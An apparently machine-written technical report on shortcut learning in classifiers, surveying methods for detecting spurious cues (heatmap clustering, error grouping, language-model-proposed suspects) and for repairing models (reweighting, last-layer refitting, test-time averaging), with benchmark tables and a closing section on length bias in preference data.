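Checking a small sample of accepted edits by hand can't rule out a harmful rate of false accepts. If a person checks 50 edits and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 5.8%, which is above the 5.6% tolerance in the example. The corrected tolerance for the birds with only the background neutralised is 3%, and showing that the rate is below that would require checking 99 edits and finding no errors.

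## How are unknown shortcuts found in a trained model?

Detecting shortcuts after training requires finding suspected shortcuts and testing whether the model relies on them, but many search methods do only the first.

### Encoded, linked to errors, or used?

Suppose the suspected shortcut in a chest X-ray classifier is the patient's sex. A developer might find that the network *encodes* sex, meaning that a simple classifier can predict it from the network's features. Sex might also be *linked to errors*, if the network misses more cases in women than in men. Neither finding shows that the network *uses* sex, meaning that its output would change if only the patient's sex changed.

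Pathology models can encode the hospital without relying on it. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) found something similar for sex in chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on two sets of 10,000 X-rays, one in which all but 50 images followed the same pairing of sex and diagnosis, and one that was balanced. A linear classifier could predict the patient's sex from both networks about equally well (AUC 0.924 and 0.909), but the network trained on balanced data had much higher worst-group accuracy.

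Errors are also ambiguous evidence of a shortcut, because a model can do badly on a group that is just rare or hard. Testing whether the model uses a cue requires changing that cue.

### Grouping heatmaps

A heatmap, or *attribution map*, gives each pixel a score for its contribution to a decision. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes one by dividing the network's output among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons, those two get relevances of 4 and 2. Repeating this down to the pixels gives scores that add up to the output.

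Nobody can study thousands of heatmaps one at a time. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, therefore grouped them automatically:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class, such as "horse".
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, which also indicates how many clearly separate groups there are.
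4. Have a person look at each group and judge whether it reflects a sensible way of recognising the object.

They applied this to an older type of image classifier, trained on about 10,000 photographs. The heatmaps for horses fell into four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two centred on a tag naming the photograph's source, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried this tag.

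Editing the images confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a neural network trained for the same task.

That network used a different shortcut, the padding at the borders of aeroplane images. It needed square images, so the software padded them, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, but the clustering revealed it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

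The method works best when a cue leaves a recognisable pattern in the heatmaps. A tint over the whole picture would be harder to find this way.

### Grouping errors

A developer can also group the model's mistakes. If most bird photographs in the training data show sky, a classifier may report birds in empty skies, and those false reports will resemble one another. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, described a method that finds such groups and names them:

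1. CLIP or a similar network converts every image into a list of numbers. It can convert phrases into comparable lists.
2. A statistical model sorts the images into groups that look alike and share the same label and prediction.
3. The method averages each group's numbers, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the closest of several thousand phrases.

Domino is a method for finding groups of inputs on which a model does badly. In tests on 1,235 cases where such a group was already known, covering photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, Domino found the group in 36% of cases, and earlier methods found it in at most 23%. Domino also suggests phrases to name the group. For photographs where the group came from a correlation, the top phrase was correct 41% of the time, and the correct name was among the top ten 55% of the time.

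On these correlation groups, simply sorting examples by true label and predicted label beat Domino's statistical model. This makes sense if one shortcut causes most errors of a given type, as when most images misclassified as birds show empty skies.

If the data contain no empty skies, the classifier makes no errors on them, and the tool has no such errors to group. A classifier can also do badly on a group because the group is rare or has many wrong labels, and Eyuboglu and colleagues included both kinds among their test cases. The word "sky" therefore only suggests a shortcut, which still has to be tested with an intervention. Eyuboglu and colleagues also warn that tools like theirs could give developers a false sense of security, because the tools will miss some failures.

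### Asking a language model for suspects

Language models can list possible cues from general knowledge, before anyone has found an error. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used this to examine models that answer questions about images. For each object, such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 listed things that often appear with it, such as a road. Filters removed suggestions that were parts of the object or were hard to detect, such as sunlight. An object detector then ranked real photographs by how clearly they showed each remaining candidate. The researchers asked the model under test whether the object was in the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked photographs, and compared its answers for the two groups.

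They reported the candidate with the largest gap for each object. On a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, recognised objects 88.0% of the time with the cue and 67.6% without it. When the object was absent, the model wrongly reported it in 11.2% of photographs with the cue and 1.4% of those without.

Picking the largest of many gaps exaggerates its size somewhat, although Hosseini and colleagues found that their gaps exceeded a random baseline. A bigger problem is that the photographs are unedited, so they may differ in more than the cue. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller, darker or partly hidden. As Ravuru and Srivastava point out, the comparison measures a correlation with the cue, not its causal effect.

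The rewriting test by Ravuru and Srivastava adds the missing edit. Their full procedure for text works as follows:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, for example whether the second sentence contains "never".
2. A program runs the code on the training data and keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
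3. The program checks whether the classifier chooses that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model edits the pattern out while keeping the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
5. The pattern counts as used if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, by more than 3 percentage points on average.

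The edits changed the conclusion about one pattern, in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". This pattern was strongly associated with contradiction (odds ratio 10), but neither BERT nor RoBERTa used it.

In a hand check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the right label, but the edits can still change something besides the pattern. When a text contains several patterns, the procedure removes them together, so the measured effect is only an upper limit on the effect of each one. A cue such as topic or writing style is hard to write as a line of code, so the search can miss it.

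### Testing a suspected cue across a dataset

Some cues are hard to edit and hard to see. A network can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, which people can't do reliably. OSCAR, a method by Achara and colleagues, compares heatmaps from three networks: the one under test, a baseline trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute. It divides every image into regions, ranks them by heatmap score, and takes each region's median rank over the test set.

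It then calculates a *partial correlation*, which removes whatever the baseline's ranking explains from the other two rankings and correlates what is left. Suppose a region ranks 40th for the baseline, 3rd for the tested network and 5th for the network that predicts sex. The tested network and the sex predictor both rely on that region more than the diagnosis seems to require, so the region raises the correlation.

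The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97 for face photographs and chest X-rays when each of the two rare groups had 25 exceptions. It was 0.89 for brain scans with a similar imbalance between sex and Alzheimer's disease. Adding exceptions to the training data lowered the correlation towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces, as expected if the networks relied less on the shortcut.

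OSCAR can therefore test a cue that people can't see, but it doesn't identify which cues to test. Someone has to suspect that the model uses sex as a shortcut and have a sex label for every image. The evidence is also correlational, because two networks can rely on the same region for different reasons.

### What if the user doesn't know what to look for?

The horse tag became a famous success for heatmaps, but it was easy to recognise once someone saw it highlighted. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help when the user has no suspect in mind. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds, and planted one of three cues in a single class:

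- a small text tag, such as a hospital's initials
- a pattern of vertical stripes
- a blurred background

To check that each model had learned its shortcut, the researchers took images without the cue that the model assigned to other classes, added the cue, and measured how often the model switched to the cue's class. A model counted as a "shortcut model" if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as a "clean model" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

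The first test was whether heatmaps reveal a known cue. For images with the tag, the researchers measured how similar each heatmap was to an ideal one that marks only the tag. On their scale, 0.2–0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high:

| Heatmap method | Hands, shortcut model | Hands, clean model | Dogs, shortcut model | Dogs, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
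| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it, so a highlighted cue is weak evidence of use. With the gradient method on dogs, the clean model looked slightly more suspicious than the shortcut model. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred-background shortcut.

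To simulate an unknown cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of the shortcut model and the clean model using only images without the cue. If the heatmaps are very similar, they can't alert the user to the shortcut. On the hand X-rays, similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35–0.39 for the other three methods, low enough to count as different on the study's scale. But a developer with one model has no clean model to compare it with, and a different heatmap doesn't identify a tag that isn't in the image.

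The other types of explanation also depended on knowing the cue. *Concept activation* (the TCAV method) measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies. When the researchers tested for the cues, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results didn't distinguish the shortcut model from the clean one. *Influence functions* rank the training images that most affected a prediction. When the model used the cue, more of the top-ranked images contained it, but only if the user had chosen a prediction on an image with the cue.

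Finally, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some of them about possible shortcuts and left the others uninformed. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Uninformed, clean model | Uninformed, shortcut model | Informed, clean model | Informed, shortcut model |
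|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made uninformed users more cautious about the shortcut model, but only informed users who were shown concept activation explanations rejected it. Users shown influence functions gave every model the same lukewarm rating.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this failure is. It offers another way to score explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and argues that some methods may be effective. The weak similarity between some heatmaps in the study by Adebayo and colleagues is consistent with that claim. An explanation can contain information about a shortcut even if people cannot extract it.

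### Have newer methods solved this?

Recent methods partly solve the problem by identifying possible shortcuts for the user. The clearest test with planted cues is by Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026). In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, they trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound. In one version of the training data, every clip of the target sound also contained a second sound, such as laughter with applause. In a clean version, the second sound was absent.

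One procedure silences or adds noise to short segments of a clip to find which ones drive the classifier's decision. It keeps the most important tenth, and six audio-language models describe the audio that remains. Another language model then extracts recurring concepts from the descriptions of 30 clips per class. A concept counts only if it is found in the descriptions from at least three of the six models.

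Four of the five classifiers had learned their planted shortcuts, judging by a significant loss of accuracy on clips without the planted sound. The procedure named three of the four: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for flowing or splashing liquid. For the fourth, wind for birds, it gave only "continuous sound". Recall was therefore three out of four, or four out of four if a listener recognises the wind in the clips. The procedure never named a planted sound for the five clean classifiers, or for the one that had not learned its shortcut (a clock for dogs).

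The test was small and used very strong correlations, and the absence of false alarms applies only to the planted sounds. The procedure also returned "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a small dog. It listed "crowd noise" for applause too, and 21 of the 30 clips carried crowd-related labels, but the researchers didn't test whether the classifier used it. A user would still have to sort real shortcuts from misheard sounds and core features, and Bolaños and colleagues did not test how well users do this.

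There is less evidence on recall for the other methods. Hosseini and colleagues aimed for precision, so they looked for strong cues and did not try to find them all. Ravuru and Srivastava had no planted cues, but they searched online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which annotators had also recorded mentions of eight demographic groups. Without using those records, the search found patterns for six of the groups and missed "male" and "female". Both classifiers used the patterns it found.

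Methods that describe cues in words are of little help with camera cues subtler than a blurred background, such as the traces a camera leaves in pixels. Stojnić and colleagues found those shortcuts because they suspected them and had records of the camera settings. Their experiments also show that the choice of test matters. When camera settings were more strongly associated with the subject of the image, the traces consistently interfered more with object recognition, but the effect on how accurately a classifier could read the settings from the network's features was less clear.

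### The same data can fit two stories

Even a perfect test of whether a model uses a feature can't establish that the feature is a shortcut. For example, editing a bird's bill in an image changes a bird classifier's output, as it should, because the bill is a legitimate cue. To call a feature a nuisance cue, a developer needs to know which features should decide the answer or which will stay reliably related to it, and ordinary training data may not contain that information.

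In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with a two-feature example, where the features can stand for the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 pictures, half from source A and half from source B, with no record of which picture came from which source. Shape and colour both match the label in 6,375 pictures, only shape matches in 1,125, only colour in 2,125, and neither in 375. Overall, shape matches the label in 75% of the pictures and colour in 85%.

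Two different stories produce exactly these counts:

| | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|
| Story 1, source A | 75% | 80% |
| Story 1, source B | 75% | 90% |
| Story 2, source A | 80% | 85% |
| Story 2, source B | 70% | 85% |
| Both stories, sources combined | 75% | 85% |

In story 1, shape determines the label apart from random errors, and the link with colour varies between sources. In story 2, colour determines the label and the link with shape varies. Within each source, the two features' errors are independent, so both stories produce exactly the same combined counts. No method that uses only the pictures and labels can identify which feature is stable. Lin and colleagues proved that a similar alternative story exists for data of this general kind.

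They also trained networks on both versions and tested them on a new source where the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. One method, EIIL, trains an ordinary model and uses it to divide the data into artificial sources, assuming that the model relies mainly on the shortcut. EIIL's accuracy was 67.2% when shape was stable and this assumption was right, but 17.8% when colour was stable and the assumption was wrong. A method given the true sources scored 66.4% and 84.7% respectively.

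Any detection method that doesn't use outside information must make a similar assumption, for example that shortcuts are the easiest features to learn or the ones that predict the label best. Such assumptions often hold, but developers can't confirm them from training data alone. Lin and colleagues note that useful outside information, such as the date or location of each example, is often easy to get. In the example, a developer who knows the source of each picture can answer the question by counting matches separately for A and B.

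Human judgement or a language model's general knowledge can also supply the missing information. For example, GPT-4 could propose a road as a nuisance cue for fire hydrants because it had learned from other data that a hydrant is still a hydrant when there is no road. Such general knowledge may be less reliable in a specialised field, where even experts may not yet know which features are stable.

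## Is repair after training as good as prevention?

Repair can work almost as well as prevention when the trained network has learned the core feature but gives the shortcut too much weight. If the network never learned the core feature, the developer has to train it again, for a total of two training runs. Repairs range from training a new network to editing only the old network's inputs.

### Retraining with different weights

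Sagawa and colleagues introduced GroupDRO in the same paper as Waterbirds. It sorts the training examples into groups by label and cue, and minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

max over groups g of (1/n_g) × Σ loss(f(x), y), summing over the n_g examples in g.

The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training data, so standard training gives them 1.2% of the weight. GroupDRO shifts weight towards them while their average loss is the highest of any group. It needs a cue label for every training example, which can be expensive. For toxic comments, someone has to record every demographic group that each comment mentions. A developer who already has these labels can use GroupDRO from the start, so it counts as a repair only if a first model revealed the cue.

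*Just Train Twice* describes a repair that needs far fewer of these labels:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop early.
2. List the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new network, counting each listed example many times.

The mistakes stand in for the missing group labels, because a network that relies on the background will misclassify many photographs of waterbirds on land. If the list contained 40 of these photographs and each counted 100 times, together they would count as much as 4,000 ordinary photographs. Stopping early matters because a fully trained network may classify every training example correctly, which would leave the list empty.

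Averaged over four image and text datasets, this raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points, closing 75% of the gap between standard training and GroupDRO. It also lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The developer still needs a small validation set with cue labels to decide when to stop training and how much weight to add.

The list of mistakes can also favour one cue over another. When Alavi used the method on UrbanCars, the accuracy gap for cars with an unusual background shrank from 8.3 points to 1.2, but the gap for unusual objects grew from 10.1 points to 16.4.

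### Refitting the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features from the rest of the network. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes *last-layer refitting*, also known as deep feature reweighting. The developer trains a network normally, freezes everything below the last layer, and fits a new last layer by logistic regression on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common.

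Suppose one feature is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and another is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If the last layer gives them weights of 1 and 1.5, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the network labels it a landbird. In the balanced set, the background doesn't help predict the label, so refitting moves its weight towards zero and the score rises to about 1.

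This only works if the network has a feature for the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds and showing them test birds on a plain grey background:

| How often background matched label in training | Worst group, ordinary test photographs | Worst group, grey background |
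|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any images of birds on the "wrong" background recognised birds about as well as the others once the background was removed.

These networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch. The top half of each picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1 as the cue, and the bottom half showed a harder core feature. When the cue matched the label in 95% or 99% of the pictures, a classifier refitted on the network's features recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained without the cue. When the match was perfect, the networks scored 0% in the worst group before refitting. Refitting still worked well if the bottom half showed digits or clothing, but not if it showed cars and trucks,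 which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1.

Alavi's experiments allow a more direct comparison with prevention, because they used the same exact edits to retrain either the last layer or the whole network. The figures are worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Standard training | Last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 87.7% | 94.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 89.1% | 94.1% |
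| Birds with watermarks | 66.5% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| Cats and dogs, trained from scratch | 0.0% | 19.0% | 71.3% |

On the three datasets with pre-trained networks, changing only the last layer achieved between two thirds and nine tenths of the gain from full retraining. On Waterbirds, this took about a minute on one graphics processor, compared with ten minutes for retraining the whole network.

Refitting the last layer mostly failed on the cats and dogs, and Alavi concludes that the network had never learned to represent the animals. A likely reason is that two or more of the four cues indicated the wrong animal in only about 1.4% of the training pictures, so recognising the animal would have reduced the loss very little. However, the datasets differ in more than whether the networks were pre-trained, and Kirichenko and colleagues repaired small networks trained from scratch, so a lack of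 pre-training doesn't rule out this repair. A developer can check whether it works by refitting the last layer on some balanced examples and measuring worst-group accuracy on others, which takes little compute.

Only the balanced examples need cue labels (*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, 2023). Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training data for these examples gave significantly worse results, so the examples should also be new to the network. Sometimes the network computes a useful feature in an earlier layer and discards it before the last one. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky therefore refitted a classifier on features selected from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks (*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, 2024).

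### How a cue spreads through the layers

A cue may start in one part of the image, but its influence spreads as the network processes the image. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how long a correction at the cue's original location can still undo its effect. They ran each image and a copy without the cue through the same network. At one layer, they replaced the internal states at the cue's location with those from the copy, then let the original run continue. The share of the cue's effect that this undid is

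W = (z(x) − z(replaced)) / (z(x) − z(without cue)),

where z is the score of the class that the network originally predicted. Suppose "waterbird" scores 6 with a water background and 2 without it. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 2.4, W is 0.9. If the same replacement at a late layer only lowers it to 5.6, W is 0.1.

Wang and Lu use the term *lock-in* for the point at which W falls below a threshold and stays there for several layers. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, with a convolutional network and a transformer, 86–93% of the cues they tested locked in, at a median of 57–66% of the way through the network. The best correction before lock-in gave worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than the best one after it.

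They used this finding to build a repair called Evidence Reset. One small network chooses a layer for each image, and another estimates what the states at the cue's location would have been without the cue. The classifier's weights stay fixed. Training requires pairs of images with and without the cue, and in use, every image needs a mask marking where the cue is.

The "remaining influence" columns below measure how far the output is from the output without the cue, with 0 meaning no difference:

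| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, remaining influence | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, remaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| Just Train Twice | 88.2% | 0.68 | 65.0% | 0.74 |
| GroupDRO | 91.0% | 0.64 | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| Last-layer refitting | 89.8% | 0.61 | 66.2% | 0.68 |
| Cue removed from the input | 85.7% | 0.36 | 63.8% | 0.41 |
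| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 | 77.3% | 0.17 |

Last-layer refitting raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 14 points, but the background still strongly influenced the output. A model can therefore improve its worst-group score while still using the cue. GroupDRO left about as much influence, although it trains every layer, so correcting late is not the only reason the influence remains.

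Lock-in means only that a developer can no longer remove the cue's effect by changing the place where the cue entered. The effect may still be removable elsewhere, and a refitted last layer can give less weight to features that carry the cue, wherever they came from. For edits to internal states, the practical advice is to act in roughly the first half of the network and to choose the layer for each image. Choosing the layer per image beat the best fixed layer by 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars.

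Removing the cue from the input left it with less influence than refitting did, but lowered accuracy on Waterbirds photographs with the usual background from 98.1% to 93.0%. The network had not trained on images without backgrounds, which probably explains much of the loss.

### Averaging predictions over edited inputs

People who use someone else's language model often have no labelled data and no access to the weights. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, therefore edit the input each time they use the model. An editor writes a version x(s) of the input for every value s of the cue, and the final prediction is a weighted average:

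F(x) = Σ w(s) × f(x(s)), summing over the values of s.

This resembles averaging a network's output over the four orientations of a slide, except that an editor changes the cue instead of rotating the slide. If the edits are perfect and the weights don't depend on the cue's original value, then F doesn't depend on it either.

One of their tasks was to judge whether a solution to a maths problem is correct when the user has added an opinion about it. Suppose a solution has a 70% chance of being correct, judged without the opinion, and that users in the training data approved of 90% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, and disapproved of the rest. Approval then multiplies the odds by 9 and disapproval divides them by 9, so the model's answer is 95% if the user approves and 21% if the user disapproves. The average of the two, with equal weights, is 58%. The same calculation gives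 42% for a solution with a 30% chance of being correct, so averaging ranks the two solutions correctly but puts both figures too close to 50%.

Matton and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, fixed weights always preserve the correct ranking. The best weights are the shares of similar solutions that came with each opinion in training. Here those shares are 66% and 34%, which give exactly 70%. The team estimated the shares from the probability that the language model assigns to each edited text, and used equal weights whenever any of three checks suggested the estimate was unreliable or unnecessary.

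They tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. The second task was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the cue. They fine-tuned the models on data with a strong link between cue and label, then reversed the link for the test. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the models:

| Fine-tuning | Task | No repair | Averaging over edits | Balanced training data |
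|---|---|---|---|---|
| On labels only | Maths | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| On labels only | Occupation | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| On text and labels | Maths | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| On text and labels | Occupation | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| None | Maths | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| None | Occupation | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

Averaging ranked the examples about as well as balanced training, or better, in three of the four comparisons. Its probabilities were less reliable on maths, where its average calibration error was 0.155, compared with 0.066 for models fine-tuned on labels only. The maths edits were also unusually easy, because the opinion was a separate sentence that a simple program could swap. The team used Claude Opus to edit the biographies.

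The repairs differ greatly in what they require:

| Repair | Information about the cue | Access to the model | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Label on every training example | Full training | One training run |
| Just Train Twice | Labels on a validation set | Full training | One short run and one full run |
| Last-layer refitting | Labels on a small balanced set | Features and last layer | Minutes |
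| Evidence Reset | Paired images for training, and a mask for every image in use | Internal states | Training two small networks, plus a correction at each use |
| Averaging over edits | The cue's name and possible values | Output probabilities, and text probabilities for estimated weights | An edit and a model run for each cue value, at each use |

### A hybrid: detect, then retrain on edits

Alavi's procedure uses a trained model to choose the edits for training the next one:

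1. **Propose.** List candidate edits, such as replacing the background. The list can come from a person or from the model's own mistakes. In the second case, a vision-language model captions the pictures that the classifier gets wrong or is least sure of, and those it classifies most confidently. A language model then turns the differences into suspected cues.
2. **Measure.** Apply each edit to held-out pictures and measure how far the gap between the class scores moves. Keep the edit if it moves the gap significantly more than harmless changes do, such as a horizontal flip.
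3. **Audit.** Check 50 accepted edits of each remaining type, and drop the type if the upper bound on its rate of false accepts exceeds 15%.
4. **Retrain.** Train the network again from its starting weights with the surviving edits, then repeat until the tests find no new type.

The audit is essential because the second step also picks out the core feature. On the birds with watermarks, Alavi included an edit that pasted in the other kind of bird and kept the old label. This edit changed the scores a great deal, as it should, and the audit rejected it because all 50 samples were wrong. Without the audit, worst-group accuracy was 85.6% instead of 98.2%. The audits in these experiments relied on either the known content of the artificial pictures or a second model, so they don't show how well human auditors would do.

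The choice of harmless edits used for comparison also matters. When the suspected cues came from the model's mistakes, Alavi first used small changes in brightness and blur. With that comparison, the test also flagged 10 of 30 sham edits, such as swapping one water background for another. Using sham edits as the comparison instead removed these false alarms and kept every real finding from the first round.

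The second step measures scores because a test that checks only for changed predictions can miss redundant shortcuts. Suppose the core feature adds 1 to the score of the right class, and each of two cues adds 0.8 when it agrees with the label and subtracts 0.8 when reversed. With both cues in agreement, the score is 2.6. Reversing either cue lowers it to 1, which leaves the prediction unchanged, but reversing both lowers it to −0.6 and makes the prediction wrong. A test that reverses one cue at a time and counts changed predictions would miss both cues, although each reversal lowers the score by 1.6.

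Alavi saw this happen on pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial cues. Randomising any single cue changed at most 1.3% of the predictions, and the version of the procedure that counted changed predictions kept no edits in three of five runs. The version that measured class scores found all eight cues in every run, and worst-group accuracy after retraining was 71.2%. Measuring probabilities can also miss a cue. If an edit lowers the gap between two class scores from 10 to 6, the probability of the first class falls by only about 0.2 percentage points, too little to pass the 3-point threshold that Ravuru and Srivastava used for text.

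### How the methods compare on benchmarks

Alavi compared the procedure with the established repairs on Waterbirds, UrbanCars, the celebrity photographs (CelebA) and Spawrious. Spawrious contains pictures of dog breeds, with the location as the cue. Its one-to-one version pairs each breed mainly with one location, and its many-to-many version gives each breed two. The table also includes ShortcutProbe, which learns shortcut directions in a trained network's features and refits the last layer to avoid them. All figures are worst-group accuracy:

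| Method | Uses cue labels? | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Yes | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% | 53.7% | 26.6% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| Last-layer refitting | Yes | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |
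| ShortcutProbe | No | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 32.7% |
| Alavi's procedure, exact edits | No | 94.0% | 94.1% | – | – | – |
| Alavi's procedure, generated edits | No | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |

On both datasets where exact edits exist, the procedure with them beat every method that uses cue labels. The version that starts from the model's mistakes did about as well (93.5% and 94.1%), provided it could choose from the benchmarks' own editing tools. But using those tools requires a cut-out of every bird or car and a supply of suitable backgrounds, which few developers have.

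With generated edits, the procedure did worse than last-layer refitting on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and CelebA, and worse than GroupDRO on the one-to-one version of Spawrious. But on the many-to-many version of Spawrious, generated edits gave the best result of any method. The procedure did worse on Waterbirds and UrbanCars mainly because many edits left the cue in place. Editing the training pictures also took 2 to 14 hours of processor time per dataset.

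The procedure failed on CelebA. The validator accepted only 13–25% of the gender edits. In one run, the audit dropped the direct gender edit because 11 of the 33 examples it checked seemed to change the hair colour or the person. That left "beard" and a sports-stadium background, and retraining the last layer on those edits lowered worst-group accuracy to 35.0%. In the other two runs, no edit passed the audit, so the procedure returned the original network. Last-layer refitting avoided this problem because it needs photographs of blond men but no gender edits.

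Alavi didn't tune the competing methods, and some have higher published scores. Just Train Twice scored 80.6% on Waterbirds in Alavi's comparison, but its published figure is 86.7%, which is still well below the 94.0% for exact edits.

Stronger networks reduce the benefit of prevention but don't eliminate it. On the birds with watermarks, Alavi tried six pre-trained networks of increasing size. Worst-group accuracy with standard training rose from 54.7% for the smallest to 85.4% for the largest, while exact edits gave 97.1% to 99.4%.

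### Is it worth selecting the edits?

In language inference, the search for shortcuts added nothing. Alavi trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts based on shared words. For example, "the judge was thanked by the lawyer" shares nearly all its words with "the judge thanked the lawyer" but doesn't imply it. A language model rewrote training pairs in 12 ways, such as adding a negation, changing names or lengthening the second sentence.

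Accuracy on HANS was 59.0% with standard training and 64.7% when training used all 12 kinds of rewrite equally. With the same number of training steps, accuracy was 62.4% when the procedure selected among the 12 kinds and 62.8% when it derived its own edits from the model's mistakes. With only three runs each, the gap between 64.7% and 62.8% could be due to chance, but selection clearly had no advantage over using all 12 kinds equally. If a developer can easily make many kinds of edit and check them, using them all may be simpler.

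The search confirmed mostly differences of style, such as "complex sentence structure", and never proposed word overlap. The language model didn't detect the overlap in the pairs, and the word counts couldn't represent it because they covered one sentence at a time. The 12 kinds of rewrite included changing the overlap, but the rewriter almost never produced the kind of misleading pair found in HANS. The best result came from a method that used prior knowledge of the cue. It trained BERT alongside a second model that saw only hand-made measures of word overlap, so that BERT gained less from learning them. Accuracy on HANS was 69.8%, and accuracy on MNLI fell by 1.3 points.

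## Is length or style in preference data ever only a nuisance?

The edits and repairs described so far rely on a right answer that stays the same when the cue changes. A waterbird is still a waterbird when the background is land. Preference pairs usually have no right answer apart from what people prefer, and people may like the cue itself.

The cue can also be part of what makes an answer good. Numbered steps make instructions for changing a tyre easier to follow, so a rater has good reason to prefer them to a dense paragraph. A numbered list would be jarring in a condolence letter. A reward model that was counterfactually invariant to lists would score an answer the same with or without one, which would be wrong in both cases.

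Length raises a further problem, because no edit changes length alone. A program can strip the bold type from an answer without changing any words, but lengthening an answer requires adding either information, which may improve it, or padding, which usually doesn't.

### Four reasons why longer answers might win

Suppose that raters choose the longer of two answers more often than the shorter one. There are four possible explanations, which also apply to lists, bold type and other matters of style:

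- **The cue improves the answer.** Someone who asks for a bedtime story probably wants more than three sentences. The reward model should keep this preference, but only for prompts where it holds.
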